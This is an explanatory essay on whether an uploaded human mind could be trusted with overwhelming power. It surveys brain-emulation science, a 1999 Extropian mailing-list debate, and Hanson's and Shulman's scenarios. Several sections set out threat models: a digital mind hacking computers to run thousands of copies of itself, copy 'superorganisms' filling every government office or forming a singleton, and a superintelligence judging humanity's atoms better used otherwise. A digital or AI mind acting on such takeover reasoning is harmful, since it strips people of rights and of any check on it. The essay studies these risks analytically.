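# Could an uploaded person be trusted with superior power?

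## What an upload is, and the question of trusting one

An upload is a human mind running as software. To make one, engineers would scan a particular person's brain, build a computer model that reproduces how that brain works, and run the model. Neuroscientists call this a whole brain emulation. Nobody has made one from a human brain so far, and for now the idea is a subject of long-range research and philosophy.

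Because an uploaded mind is software, it might think faster on a powerful computer than any biological human (a person who has not gone through uploading), and it might copy itself or rewrite parts of itself. It could gain more power than anyone has had before. People behave tolerably partly because others can punish them and partly because they need others, and a powerful enough upload might be free of both pressures. Could anyone then trust it, and would a promise made before uploading make any difference?

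### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

The uploading method that many expect to come first destroys the original brain. The philosopher David Chalmers describes it in *Mind Uploading* (2014). Technicians freeze the brain, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. Chalmers also describes a gradual method, in which tiny devices attach to single neurons, learn to imitate them and replace them one by one until a computer does all the brain's processing. A scan could conceivably leave the living brain intact, though Chalmers saw no technology for this coming soon. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload made by any of these methods would be the same person as the original.

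*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of the work involved. Researchers would first record the living brain's activity, because a wiring diagram alone does not show how strongly or how fast each neuron responds. After death, they would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph the sections under a microscope and trace every neuron from one section to the next. Modellers would then build the network in software and adjust it until its activity matched the recordings. Finally, they would connect it to a simulated or robotic body so that it could sense and move.

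The same survey follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the author's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

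That difference matters for trust because a program trained on a woman's diary could repeat her promises in her own voice without containing any of what made her keep them. No diary covers the situation that worries people, in which she holds overwhelming power. Only an emulation could carry her character into that situation, and only to the extent that the scan captured the structure her character depends on.

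### What uploading assumes about minds

Uploading can work only if a computer can reproduce what the parts of a brain do. Chalmers notes that no program could exactly copy a neuron whose response to its inputs followed no computable rule. In practice, nobody knows how much detail a model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues say that glial cells (brain cells other than neurons), hormones and the diffusion of signalling molecules may matter, among other things, and they expect that only experiments will settle the question.

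Whether an upload would be conscious is a separate difficulty. Some theorists hold that only living tissue can be conscious, while functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers leans towards functionalism and supports it with an argument about gradual uploading. If a person's neurons were replaced one at a time with perfect functional duplicates, the person's behaviour would never change. Consciousness would have to vanish at a single replacement, fade while the person insisted that nothing had happened, or stay throughout. Chalmers finds the first two outcomes very hard to believe, but someone who thinks that consciousness is essentially biological can still accept one of them.

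The dispute matters less for trust than one might expect, because a perfect functional copy would act as the original would have, whether or not it felt anything. It could keep its word or seize power under either theory.

Learning matters more. Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on several scales, including one for plasticity (the capacity of connections to change). A network with fixed connections sits at the "pure simulation" end of that scale, and one that keeps growing and pruning connections sits at the other. A mind with fixed connections could hardly form a lasting memory, so an upload would need plasticity to work as a mind. But plasticity would also leave its character open to change, so even a flawless copying process could not guarantee that its values would stay the same.

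### How far the science has come

Most of the progress has been in small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped its whole nervous system about ten times. For the adult fruit fly, with roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (the junctions between neurons), they have finished wiring maps, or connectomes, of a female's brain and a male's entire central nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

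Work on mammalian brains is at a much earlier stage. The largest dense reconstruction from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of similar size makes up 0.00007% of the brain. At the time of the survey, researchers had fully checked 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells.

Recording brain activity lags behind mapping brain structure. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once, cell by cell. The nearest cases are the larval zebrafish, at about 80% of the brain, and the worm, at about half its neurons. The usual method takes between 1 and 30 readings a second, too few to catch every electrical pulse. A living brain can't be kept under a microscope for as long as the work takes, as dead tissue can, and they expect recording in large brains to stay sparse for the foreseeable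 future. A human upload would therefore depend on inferring how cells behave from how they look, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Even a complete map of a brain's connections does not reveal which neurons are enough to produce a given computation. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of the fly connectomes, says that a connectome "describes possibility, not sufficiency". Still, models built on the fly's wiring do predict how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. The company Eon Systems has also joined a simulated fly connectome to a virtual body that walks and grooms, according to the show notes for the podcast episode *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*. Talk of an uploaded fly has been disputed, for instance in a Verge article headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer", which *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites. Wiring and activity data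 from the same individual are very rare, so the present models come closer to describing how flies in general work than to copying one fly.

Computers can now simulate a network as large as a human brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran one with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They used MRI scans to decide how many neurons to place in each region and how likely regions were to connect, then drew the individual connections at random. To save memory, their program regenerates synapses from a random seed when it needs them instead of storing them. The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence to set plasticity values for a whole brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of Zanichelli and colleagues' survey, says that even a minimal emulation must be constrained by an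 accurate synapse-level connectome. CerebroSim has no such map, and none of its neurons corresponds to a particular neuron in a real person's brain.

Forecasts nevertheless put a human emulation within the lifetime of many people now alive. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short companion to the survey, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade for low hundreds of millions of dollars, and names experimental data as the main obstacle, ahead of hardware and algorithms. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) expects a coarse model of the mouse brain within five years and a functional digital twin of the human brain in about twenty. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report put the cost of proofreading a full mouse connectome at $7–21 billion. Maximilian Schons, who helped write the survey, explains in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on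 a Computer* that he has changed his mind and now thinks better microscopy, protein labels and automatic tracing could deliver the whole map in about five years for $100 million. He expects a human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives much the same estimate.

These forecasts are not independent, since an Allen Institute scientist also worked on the survey. People who build a field also tend to be hopeful about it. The forecasts concern a working human brain model in general. Zanichelli and colleagues do not cover whether a model would preserve personality, so their timetable does not show how fine a scan would have to be to carry over a particular person's conscience.

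### The exchange of March 1999

People were arguing about whether to trust an upload long before this work. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined uploads arriving before human-level artificial intelligence and coming to dominate the world. It appeared in *Extropy*, a magazine of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists centred in California. Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000) portrayed them critically as people who wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and abolish governments along the way. They held much of their discussion on an email list, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) lists Sandberg, later a co-author of the 2008 framework, among its most active members.

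On 25 March 1999, in a thread titled "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", members of the list discussed who should upload first. They used "Power" for a being of vastly superhuman intelligence and "Singularity" for the moment when such beings appear. One participant, who signed himself Den Otter (1999), held that any Power other than oneself, whether it had begun as a human or a machine, was an unacceptable threat, because ordinary people could not predict it and would be completely at its mercy. He thought a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself.

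Michael Lorrey (1999) replied that on those terms nobody would ever upload, since someone has to go first. He wrote that it came down to trust, and asked den Otter whom he trusted. Lorrey proposed interviewing the candidates and having them swear something like an oath of office.

"No-one of course," den Otter answered. He argued that screening would catch bad liars and unstable people but miss the dangerous ones, who could cheat the tests or bribe the testers. The rich and powerful might refuse to take part. He also worried that a person's ethics might change after uploading in ways nobody could foresee, which even a perfect test could not prevent. The kindest candidate might turn into a mass murderer. He allowed that the reverse might happen too, but asked whether anyone would bet their life on it.

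Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose plans for artificial intelligence had started the thread, would not trust a human either. He preferred an artificial mind whose source code he could read. But Yudkowsky (1999) thought that if a large organisation chose the first upload, it would pick a good altruist who respected other people's goals, and he named Lee Daniel Crocker, a fellow member of the list.

Crocker declined the compliment, writing "I wouldn't trust me if I were them" in a message that Lorrey quoted in his reply. He gave two reasons. First, he was an altruist because he could not get what he wanted without other people's cooperation, and if that changed, his attitude would probably change too. Second, he tolerated people with other goals partly because he was unsure that his own were better. If he became a superintelligence and concluded rationally that some of humanity's atoms had a better use,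 he was "more committed to rationality than to humanity".

Lorrey then asked whether Crocker would keep a promise to do no harm "on mere principle" if humanity could no longer "get" him for breaking it. Lorrey hoped to find people whose sense of who they were depended on their integrity, and he also proposed some technical and political safeguards. He expected integrity and trust, more than technology, to be the wall between humanity and the Singularity.

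Yudkowsky's reply that evening did not take up the promise. How the Powers would treat humanity, he wrote, was "a fifty-fifty coinflip".

The exchange is limited evidence because Crocker was predicting his own conduct in a situation he had never been in, and the candour of his admission does not make the prediction accurate. A less honest person might have promised more and behaved worse. Crocker did, however, clearly describe two ways a decent person could become dangerous, one of which requires no selfishness.

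### Ability, desire, promise and knowledge

The messages mix several questions whose answers can vary independently. One is whether an upload *could* dominate everyone else, which depends on computing, economics and force. Den Otter, Lorrey and Crocker all assumed it could and argued about the rest. Another is whether it would *want* to, which depends on its character and motives. Crocker's two reasons and den Otter's fear of changed ethics all address this second question.

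Lorrey's question about a promise arises only if the upload has some reason to break it. In the hard case, which Crocker described, the upload has concluded that harming people would make the world better. To keep its promise, it would then have to act against its own best judgement.

An upload might be perfectly safe but unable to show this to others, and mistrust can do damage even when it is mistaken. Yudkowsky thought that if people believed only one human could ever become a Power, each would try to sabotage the others' attempts, which he called a snake-pit. He also thought that someone would get scared and bomb den Otter's laboratories if den Otter ever came close to succeeding.

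### The case for danger

Put together, the worries of 1999 form an argument that runs as follows.

1. An uploaded person could gain a decisive advantage, a lead in power so large that its holder could override everyone else's resistance.
2. A decisive advantage would free the upload from external restraint, which is anything outside a person that makes wrongdoing costly, such as punishment, dependence on others or loss of reputation.
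3. Inner restraint, meaning whatever in a person's own character holds them back when no cost threatens (conscience, empathy, a sense of honour), is too weak to do the work alone, or may change after uploading.
4. A promise made beforehand replaces neither. Nobody could enforce it, and it would hold the upload only through the inner restraint that premise 3 puts in doubt.
5. Biological humans could not tell in advance whose restraint would last.

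Therefore biological humans would have no good reason to trust an uploaded person with such power, whatever that person had promised.

The conclusion is about grounds for trust. Predicting that an upload would dominate anyone would require a stronger third premise, that inner restraint probably *would* fail. Den Otter's argument needs only the weaker "may", because he was thinking of a bet with everyone's lives at stake. But "may change" is true of everyone who has held office, and people still give one another power. The argument singles out uploads only if they are more likely to fail than other rulers, or if the damage would be much harder to undo.

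Premise 2 does not follow from the definition of a decisive advantage. An upload that could defeat all resistance might still need people to keep the power stations running, or might want their company. Crocker himself listed intellectual competition among his reasons for tolerating other people, though a mind far beyond human ability might get little of it from humans.

Yudkowsky challenged premise 3 in passing when he asked den Otter whether he would kill off his fellow humans if his self were preserved, implying that he wouldn't. This reply works for someone whose concern for others is part of the self and survives the change. It doesn't work for Crocker, who had described his own altruism as a consequence of needing people. He could become dangerous even if the upload preserved his self, because he would no longer need people.

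Lorrey hoped to escape premise 4. He was relying on one form of inner restraint, the kind of integrity that makes breaking one's word feel like ceasing to be oneself. He did not claim that a promise could work without any inner restraint, but he thought this kind might hold where sympathy or self-interest failed. A person who had it might keep a promise to people who could neither help nor harm them. They would also have to keep it after becoming far more intelligent than anyone who could argue the point and coming to believe that the promise had been a mistake.

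## How powerful an uploaded mind could become

Den Otter, Lorrey and Crocker assumed that the first person to upload could overpower everyone else. Whether that is right depends largely on questions they didn't address, such as how much computing power the upload could obtain and who else would be competing with it.

An upload would start with the abilities of the person whose brain was scanned. It could also run faster, copy itself, rewrite itself and save its state, and it might work unusually well with its own copies.

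### Speed

A model of a brain runs as fast as its hardware allows. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. Hanson calculated that a human-shaped body 7 mm tall could hold a brain running about 260 times faster than ours on 16 watts, if engineers could build computers from molecular machinery. The Earth would feel bigger to such a person, because messages would seem to take longer to cross it.

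Current simulations are far slower than real brains. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of 86 billion simplified neurons that ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processors. An earlier model of the human cerebellum, on Japan's K supercomputer, ran 578 times slower than real time. The main obstacles are now memory and the connections between processors, more than processing power.

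Those connections also limit how fast an upload could run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that the maximum is probably about five times human speed, on a machine with the equivalent of 20,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI). The program has to update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the processors must finish one step before any can begin the next. At 100 times human speed, each step would have to fit into one microsecond, which is about as long as a single message takes to travel across the network and back. The figures are rough, and the writer worked them out with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote most of the appendices. They assume chips like today's, and hardware designed for brain models could do better.

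Adding processors speeds up only the work they can share. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from using *n* processors instead of one as 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*), where *f* is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. If 99% of the work can run in parallel, no number of processors will make the whole task more than 100 times faster. Sotala suggests that spare processors might instead give a mind something like a larger working memory, so it could follow more trains of thought at once. For an upload, that would mean changing the mind's design.

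### Copies and saved states

Raising and training a person takes two or three decades, whereas a copy of a trained upload could start work at once. The number of copies would depend on the hardware available, which an upload might buy or steal. Sotala estimated that a digital mind as good at hacking as the best malware authors of 2012 might capture enough home computers to run 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed that each computer would be a hundred times more powerful than the machines of the day, and that the mind would need only 10^13 operations a second. The estimates he cites for an upload, however, start at 10^18 operations a second, which is more than the whole captured network could provide.

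Copying would also let technicians reuse a mind at its best. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes saving an upload's state when she is rested and alert, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy when the task is done. For longer work, technicians would save a new state after a copy had learned the job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The practice would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds, and it would work smoothly only if those minds accepted deletion.

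The same technique could speed up training. Thousands or millions of copies could try different ways of learning a skill, and the best performer would become the template for the next generation.

### Self-modification

Experimenters could alter an uploaded mind by mimicking the effects of drugs, brain surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, while a few might make it more productive. Sotala adds that an upload might remove its own boredom and fatigue, correct some of its biases, or design new mental abilities, such as perceiving computer code as directly as we perceive colour.

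The ability to improve its own mind is the least certain of an upload's advantages. An upload would be a copy of a mind that its makers may not understand, and Sotala expects it to be harder to improve than an artificial mind designed to be improved. There is also a danger that changing how it thinks could change what it values.

Making the emulation program more efficient would be easier than improving the mind that runs on it. Hanson expected engineers to achieve efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude early on by simplifying the program, and then to find further gains much harder. Shulman quotes him in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* and notes that a billion-dollar emulation project might employ thousands of researchers, who would gain expertise as they worked. If some of them uploaded, their copies could keep looking for efficiency gains. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial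 Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) reasons that an emulation could presumably also design AIs, because human brains can.

### Coordination among copies

Large groups often fail to pursue even goals that all their members share. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson's explanation that each member's contribution makes little difference to the result, so each does better by leaving the work to others. Copies that cared only about a common aim would not have this problem and would not need the contracts and policing that other groups do.

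But copying a person does not by itself produce copies that cooperate well. Two copies of a selfish man would each look out for himself, and their interests could conflict once their lives diverged. Copies would cooperate well only if the original person cared about something other than their own future, or regarded the other copies as part of themselves.

### What 10,000 fast copies could do

An upload running at 1,000 times human speed would live through about 2.7 years in a day and 1,000 years in a calendar year. In that calendar year, 10,000 such copies would do a total of 10 million subjective years of thinking.

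In a year, the copies would do 10 million years of thinking, as much as the people of a country about the size of Portugal. That is a small part of humanity, but unlike any country's people, the copies would share one set of memories and could spend 19 years planning a response to a crisis that lasts a week. They would also share blind spots. Hanson expected large families of copies to do worse than varied groups in work that depends on creativity.

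The calculation assumes there is enough hardware. At 20,000 H100s per upload, 10,000 copies would need 200 million of them, while the forum post's forecast for the whole world at the end of 2027 is the equivalent of about 100 million. Even with enough chips, the copies would reach only five times human speed by the post's estimate, so together they would do 50,000 subjective years of thinking a year, or 0.5% of the figure in the example.

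Energy could be another limit. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many ways the technology might arrive. In most of them the first emulation used far more power than a biological brain, and in some it used more than the world's electricity production at the time of writing. In an interview for Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson pictured cities of uploads where pipes for cooling fluid would fill about half the volume.

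Physical experiments would slow the copies down as well. If thinking takes up 90% of a research project and waiting for results takes the other 10%, thinking 1,000 times faster finishes the project only about ten times sooner. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature, and to someone running at 1,000 times human speed, two months would feel like about 164 years. More copies could run more experiments at once, but they couldn't make the cells grow faster.

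An upload would need other people too. Hanson notes that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues, and at first most of an upload's colleagues would be biological. While factories and offices still ran at human speed, a much faster mind might not be worth the extra hardware. To turn good plans into power over others, the upload would have to persuade, pay or force people to carry out those plans, or control machines that could.

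### Hanson's market of competing uploads

Hanson expected uploads to transform the world without any one of them ruling it. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. The copy would have to find its own work and might start out owing the cost of its computer. She might agree if the copy could still expect to earn enough for a life worth living. While wages stayed above that level, she or other uploads like her would keep agreeing. Even if only a few were willing, the growing supply of lawyers would push wages down towards the least that any capable upload would accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers might be copies of one person.

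As this spread to other trades, selection would start to favor some values over others. Uploads who disliked being copied would become rare. Those who valued life even when it was hard or short would multiply, and lenders would seek them out as the borrowers most likely to repay. Biological humans' wages would collapse, but total wealth would grow quickly, so those who owned land or shares might live comfortably on the returns.

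Hanson did see one way power could become concentrated. If scanning was expensive, or if computers were already cheap enough to run the first uploads very fast, later uploads might never catch up with the first ones' experience. Billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every kind of job. He argued against delaying the technology partly for this reason, since computers would keep improving during the delay.

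Hanson thought uploads were unlikely to take over violently. He compared them to short people, who could probably kill all the tall people tonight if they organised themselves. They don't, because some of their best friends are tall and because a society that allowed one such massacre might turn on people with blond hair next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so Hanson wanted uploads to live, work and trade among biological humans, without being owned or especially heavily taxed.

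The comparison with short and tall people is weakest in the most dangerous case, a large group of copies running many times faster than biological humans. Short and tall people think at the same speed and grow up in the same families, but these copies might have few close ties with biological humans and would be more like a foreign nation. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a critique of Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, doubts that biological humans would keep their investment income, because very clever uploads should find a way to take it. That is possible, but the article doesn't explain how. If uploads relied on property rights to protect themselves from one another, they would have some reason to respect everyone's property.

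### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman argued that competition among uploads would shift from individuals to "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some people already hold views that might lead them to behave this way. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Someone who believes the person survives might think of being deleted as losing a day's memories. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, especially if another copy would carry on their life's projects.

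Such a group could use saved states and mass experiments freely, because its members would not try to escape. It could also profit from its improvements without relying on the law. A company that had trained an exceptional worker would have to guard against pirate copies, whereas members of a superorganism could agree not to copy themselves too often. In a market where wages barely covered the cost of computing, even a modest advantage would let one group outbid the others for hardware, and uploads who cared mainly about themselves could no longer afford the computing they needed to exist.

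A government might forbid all this, but a country that allowed superorganisms could soon be far stronger than one that banned them, and might disarm the weaker country. Shulman thought an upload economy could double in size within weeks.

He also considered war between two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first, but with retaliation killing 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. For people who care about their own survival, a 90% chance of death is a powerful reason not to attack. A superorganism could rebuild its members from saved states on new hardware and might regard the loss as routine, in which case the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

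Once in power, a superorganism could fill an army, a police force and a civil service with copies of one trusted mind. It would soon replace each copy, before that copy's loyalties could drift. If several superorganisms could also reliably inspect one another, they might combine into what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to govern the whole world. Shulman thought this could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

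### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that in nature and in human organisations, values are shared more strongly on small scales than on large ones. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species do, and a team agrees more than a nation. He thought Shulman was treating values as a small file that any number of minds could easily share. But a mind's values may be closely connected to everything else in it, and as its parts adapt to different work, their values may drift apart in ways that are hard to detect and correct.

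Making many brief copies of one mind would avoid this drift, but Hanson thought it would slow innovation. Copies doing different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they learn into a single mind. The mind that is best on average may also be worse at each job than a specialist. And humans already form loyal teams easily, so pushing loyalty much further might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

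Hanson also believed that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the gains that Shulman described. An upload could agree before being copied that the new copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Uploads would already need property rights to protect them from copies of other people, so applying those rights within a family of copies would add little cost.

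The two men partly agree. In 1994 Hanson also expected selection to favour uploads who thought of a copy's death as much like forgetting a party at which they had been too drunk. They disagree about whether people with that attitude would also devote themselves to a common cause, since someone could accept the end of their own copy without caring about the aims of a million others.

None of the organisms or firms in Hanson's examples could restore a member to an earlier state, which weakens the comparison because Shulman's whole argument depends on that ability. But Shulman's method has a problem that is hard to avoid, because copies that exist too briefly to become disloyal also have little time to learn. Saving a new state after each useful lesson would preserve the learning, but also any change in values that came with it.

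The war example doesn't depend on productivity, and Hanson accepted that coordination can bring huge gains in war. But the example assumes that survivors and saved states would last long enough for the group to rebuild. Ordinary self-interested uploads with safe backups might also fear war less than we do, so the difference between the two powers could be smaller than Shulman supposed.

Who would need to be trustworthy depends on whether Hanson or Shulman is right. In Hanson's market, no single upload would have a decisive advantage, and competition would strongly influence what kind of people became common. In Shulman's scenario, copies with the character of one person, or of a few, might hold every government office.

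### Timing and computer security

An upload's lead would also depend on when the technology arrived. Sandberg's model measures this by "overshoot", the number of emulations a million dollars could run on the day the first one works. In 56% of the 100,000 scenarios he generated, computing power was the last requirement to be met, and a million dollars could then run at most one emulation. People would have years of warning as researchers emulated smaller brains first.

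In another 35% of scenarios, the last step was a breakthrough in neuroscience, and in 8% it was scanning, so powerful computers would already exist by then. Overshoot in these cases was mostly below 1,000, but in some scenarios it reached the billions. A breakthrough in neuroscience could surprise the public after decades of apparent failure. If scanning came last, a few brains might serve as templates for a great many emulations. Sandberg warned that the model largely combines his own guesses. When he used different data on computing costs, the share of scenarios in which hardware came last fell to 32%.

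Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also suggested, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understood them might be safer, because more people could then be among the first uploads.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought computer security was important. If owners can keep control of their processors, an upload has to buy or rent the computing it uses, and other people can refuse to provide it. They expected emulation to be comparatively safe under those conditions. If processing time is easy to steal, an upload that is good at hacking can use it to run more copies of itself, and they thought emulation would then be more likely to destabilise international politics. Security also affects whether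 researchers should publish their methods. Open research should make emulation safer if computers are secure, but might make it more dangerous if they are deeply and unavoidably insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured openness.

Their advice to move early has become harder to follow because companies have since built so much computing capacity for AI. By the forum post's figures, the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 could have run about 900 uploads, though no one knew how to make one.

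### The first upload among AI systems

Few people who study the question still expect uploads to arrive before human-level artificial intelligence, as in Hanson's 1994 scenario. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) thought emulations, if anyone ever made them, would probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most kinds of mental work. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that emulation research could itself strengthen the AI that uploads would compete with, because scientists would have to make partial emulations before whole ones, and AI developers could use what was learned from them.

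*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that running one upload would cost about $40,000 an hour, and that the same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A model could draft a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, whereas an upload would need several hours at $40,000 each. The post acknowledges that such comparisons are not like for like, and they leave out how good the memo would be. But the difference in cost is so large that an upload on hardware like today's would be unlikely to outthink everyone else through speed or numbers.

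Engineers might reduce the computing an upload needs by training a smaller program to imitate a full emulation. One estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is hundreds of times lower than the post's figure for emulating a brain in detail. But nobody knows whether the smaller program would still behave like the original person over months or years, so the uploads that are easiest to make in large numbers might also be the ones whose character is most in doubt.

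An early balance of power might not last. Sotala warned that digital minds might be weak for years until a breakthrough in hardware or software made them considerably more powerful. Rival coalitions might also keep one another in check until something upset the balance. An upload could also become powerful by controlling AI systems, although a biological human controlling the same systems would have about the same advantage.

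The old assumption that uploads would have no superior rivals might hold if governments stopped AI development before it went much further but allowed emulation to continue. Uploads might then be the most capable minds anyone was permitted to run. The post gives about a 1% chance that such a halt holds and uploads prove useful for safety.

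## What stops people from dominating others, and what would still stop an upload

People who worry about uploads sometimes call a sufficiently powerful one "unconstrained". This could mean that nobody else can hold the upload back, or it could make the much stronger claim that nothing does. Superior force or intelligence directly weakens only external restraints. Whether anything would still stop the upload depends on how much of ordinary decency comes from inside a person, which philosophers have debated since Plato.

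### Which restraints superiority would remove

An upload might escape different external restraints at different times. Retaliation and legal punishment would stop working as soon as it had a decisive advantage, because police, courts and armies can restrain only someone they can overpower.

An upload could still depend on other people's work after it became hard to destroy, until machines or its own copies could replace those people. It might also need nobody and still be easy to destroy, for example if it ran on a solar-powered computer in a desert.

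Reputation would still partly restrain an upload. A person with a bad reputation loses customers and allies, and an upload that needed neither could ignore that loss. But people also hate being despised, even when it does them no practical harm. That feeling is part of their character, and winning a war would not remove it.

Conscience, empathy, a sense of honour and lack of interest in ruling don't disappear just because someone has become able to win a fight. Power may weaken them indirectly, which psychologists have tried to test by experiment, and an upload might edit them out. Before asking whether inner restraint would last, it helps to know how much it affects people's behaviour now. That is hard to observe because inner and external restraints usually act together. A shopkeeper who gives the right change may be honest, or may be afraid of losing customers.

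### The ring of Gyges

Plato tries to separate them with a story in *Republic*. Glaucon, one of Socrates' companions, describes a shepherd in Lydia, an ancestor of Gyges. After an earthquake, the shepherd finds a gold ring on a corpse in a chasm. The ring makes him invisible when he turns its setting towards his palm. He gets himself chosen as a messenger to the king, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

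Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He claims that both would behave the same way, because nobody would be firm enough to leave other people's property alone once he could take it safely. He calls this a great proof that "no one is just of his own will but only from constraint".

Glaucon also offers a theory of where justice comes from. Doing wrong benefits the wrongdoer, but less than it harms the victim. People too weak to do wrong without also suffering it therefore agree not to wrong one another. A man who had that power would be mad to join them. Glaucon doesn't believe this himself, but he argues for it as strongly as he can so that Socrates will answer it. Socrates spends much of the dialogue arguing that injustice disorders the soul of whoever commits it, so it would not benefit them even if they went unpunished.

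The story is weak evidence because Glaucon predicts what the just man would do and then treats his prediction as proof. People sometimes return lost money when nobody could have known they had found it, so the claim cannot be true of everyone. But lost money is a much smaller temptation than a kingdom.

The ring also differs from an upload's advantage because it only hides its wearer, who still has to sleep and who needed the queen's help. A dominant upload might act openly, against people who knew it had wronged them but could do nothing about it. It could still feel shame in front of them, which the ring's wearer would avoid.

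Glaucon goes on to suggest a better test of whether a man values justice for its own sake. The man would lose every reward for seeming just and have a reputation for the worst injustice, and he would pass if he stayed just until he died. Nobody choosing a candidate for uploading could run this test, because the candidate would know that good behaviour might be rewarded with superior power.

### Hobbes on equality

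Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in strength, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought their minds were even more equal, because prudence is only experience, which "equal time equally bestows on all men" who attend to the same things.

An upload could upset the equality between people in both vulnerability and experience. Its saved copies would survive a plot against any one machine, and if it ran much faster than its neighbours, it would gain more experience than they did in the same time.

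Hobbes thought that equality leads people to fight. People of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, so they compete, and since any of them might kill any other, each has a reason to strike first. He thought it reasonable for a man to go on mastering others "till he see no other power great enough to endanger him". But nobody among equals can master everyone else, so they have a reason to accept a government that protects them all.

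An upload with a decisive advantage would have nobody left to fear, so Hobbes's defensive motive for conquest would no longer apply. On this account, the most dangerous time is while the upload is still gaining power, when it is strong enough to frighten other people but they can still destroy it. Yudkowsky had this sort of situation in mind when he predicted that someone would bomb den Otter's laboratories.

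Hobbes also considered what someone past that point would be entitled to do. In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he wrote that people gave up their natural right to rule everyone else because none of them could enforce it. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone else, and defend them and himself, as he saw fit. Hobbes was explaining God's authority, and his argument is about what such a being may do, so a person with the same right might still not want to use it.

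### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, David Hume describes the closest match to the position of biological humans under a dominant upload. He imagines a species of rational creatures living among people, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks that common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice, and they could have no rights or property against us. In his view, people keep rules of justice because the rules are useful among those who can help and harm one another, and they would be useless between us and these creatures.

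Gentle treatment without justice could still be a kind of domination. A kind upload might feed everyone, cure their diseases and grieve when they died. It might also clear a city because it wanted the site, or forbid people to climb mountains, and people would have no claim that it felt bound to respect. Hume writes of imagined rational creatures too weak to resist us that "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". People could correctly judge an upload to be kind and still lose every freedom that depends on having rights.

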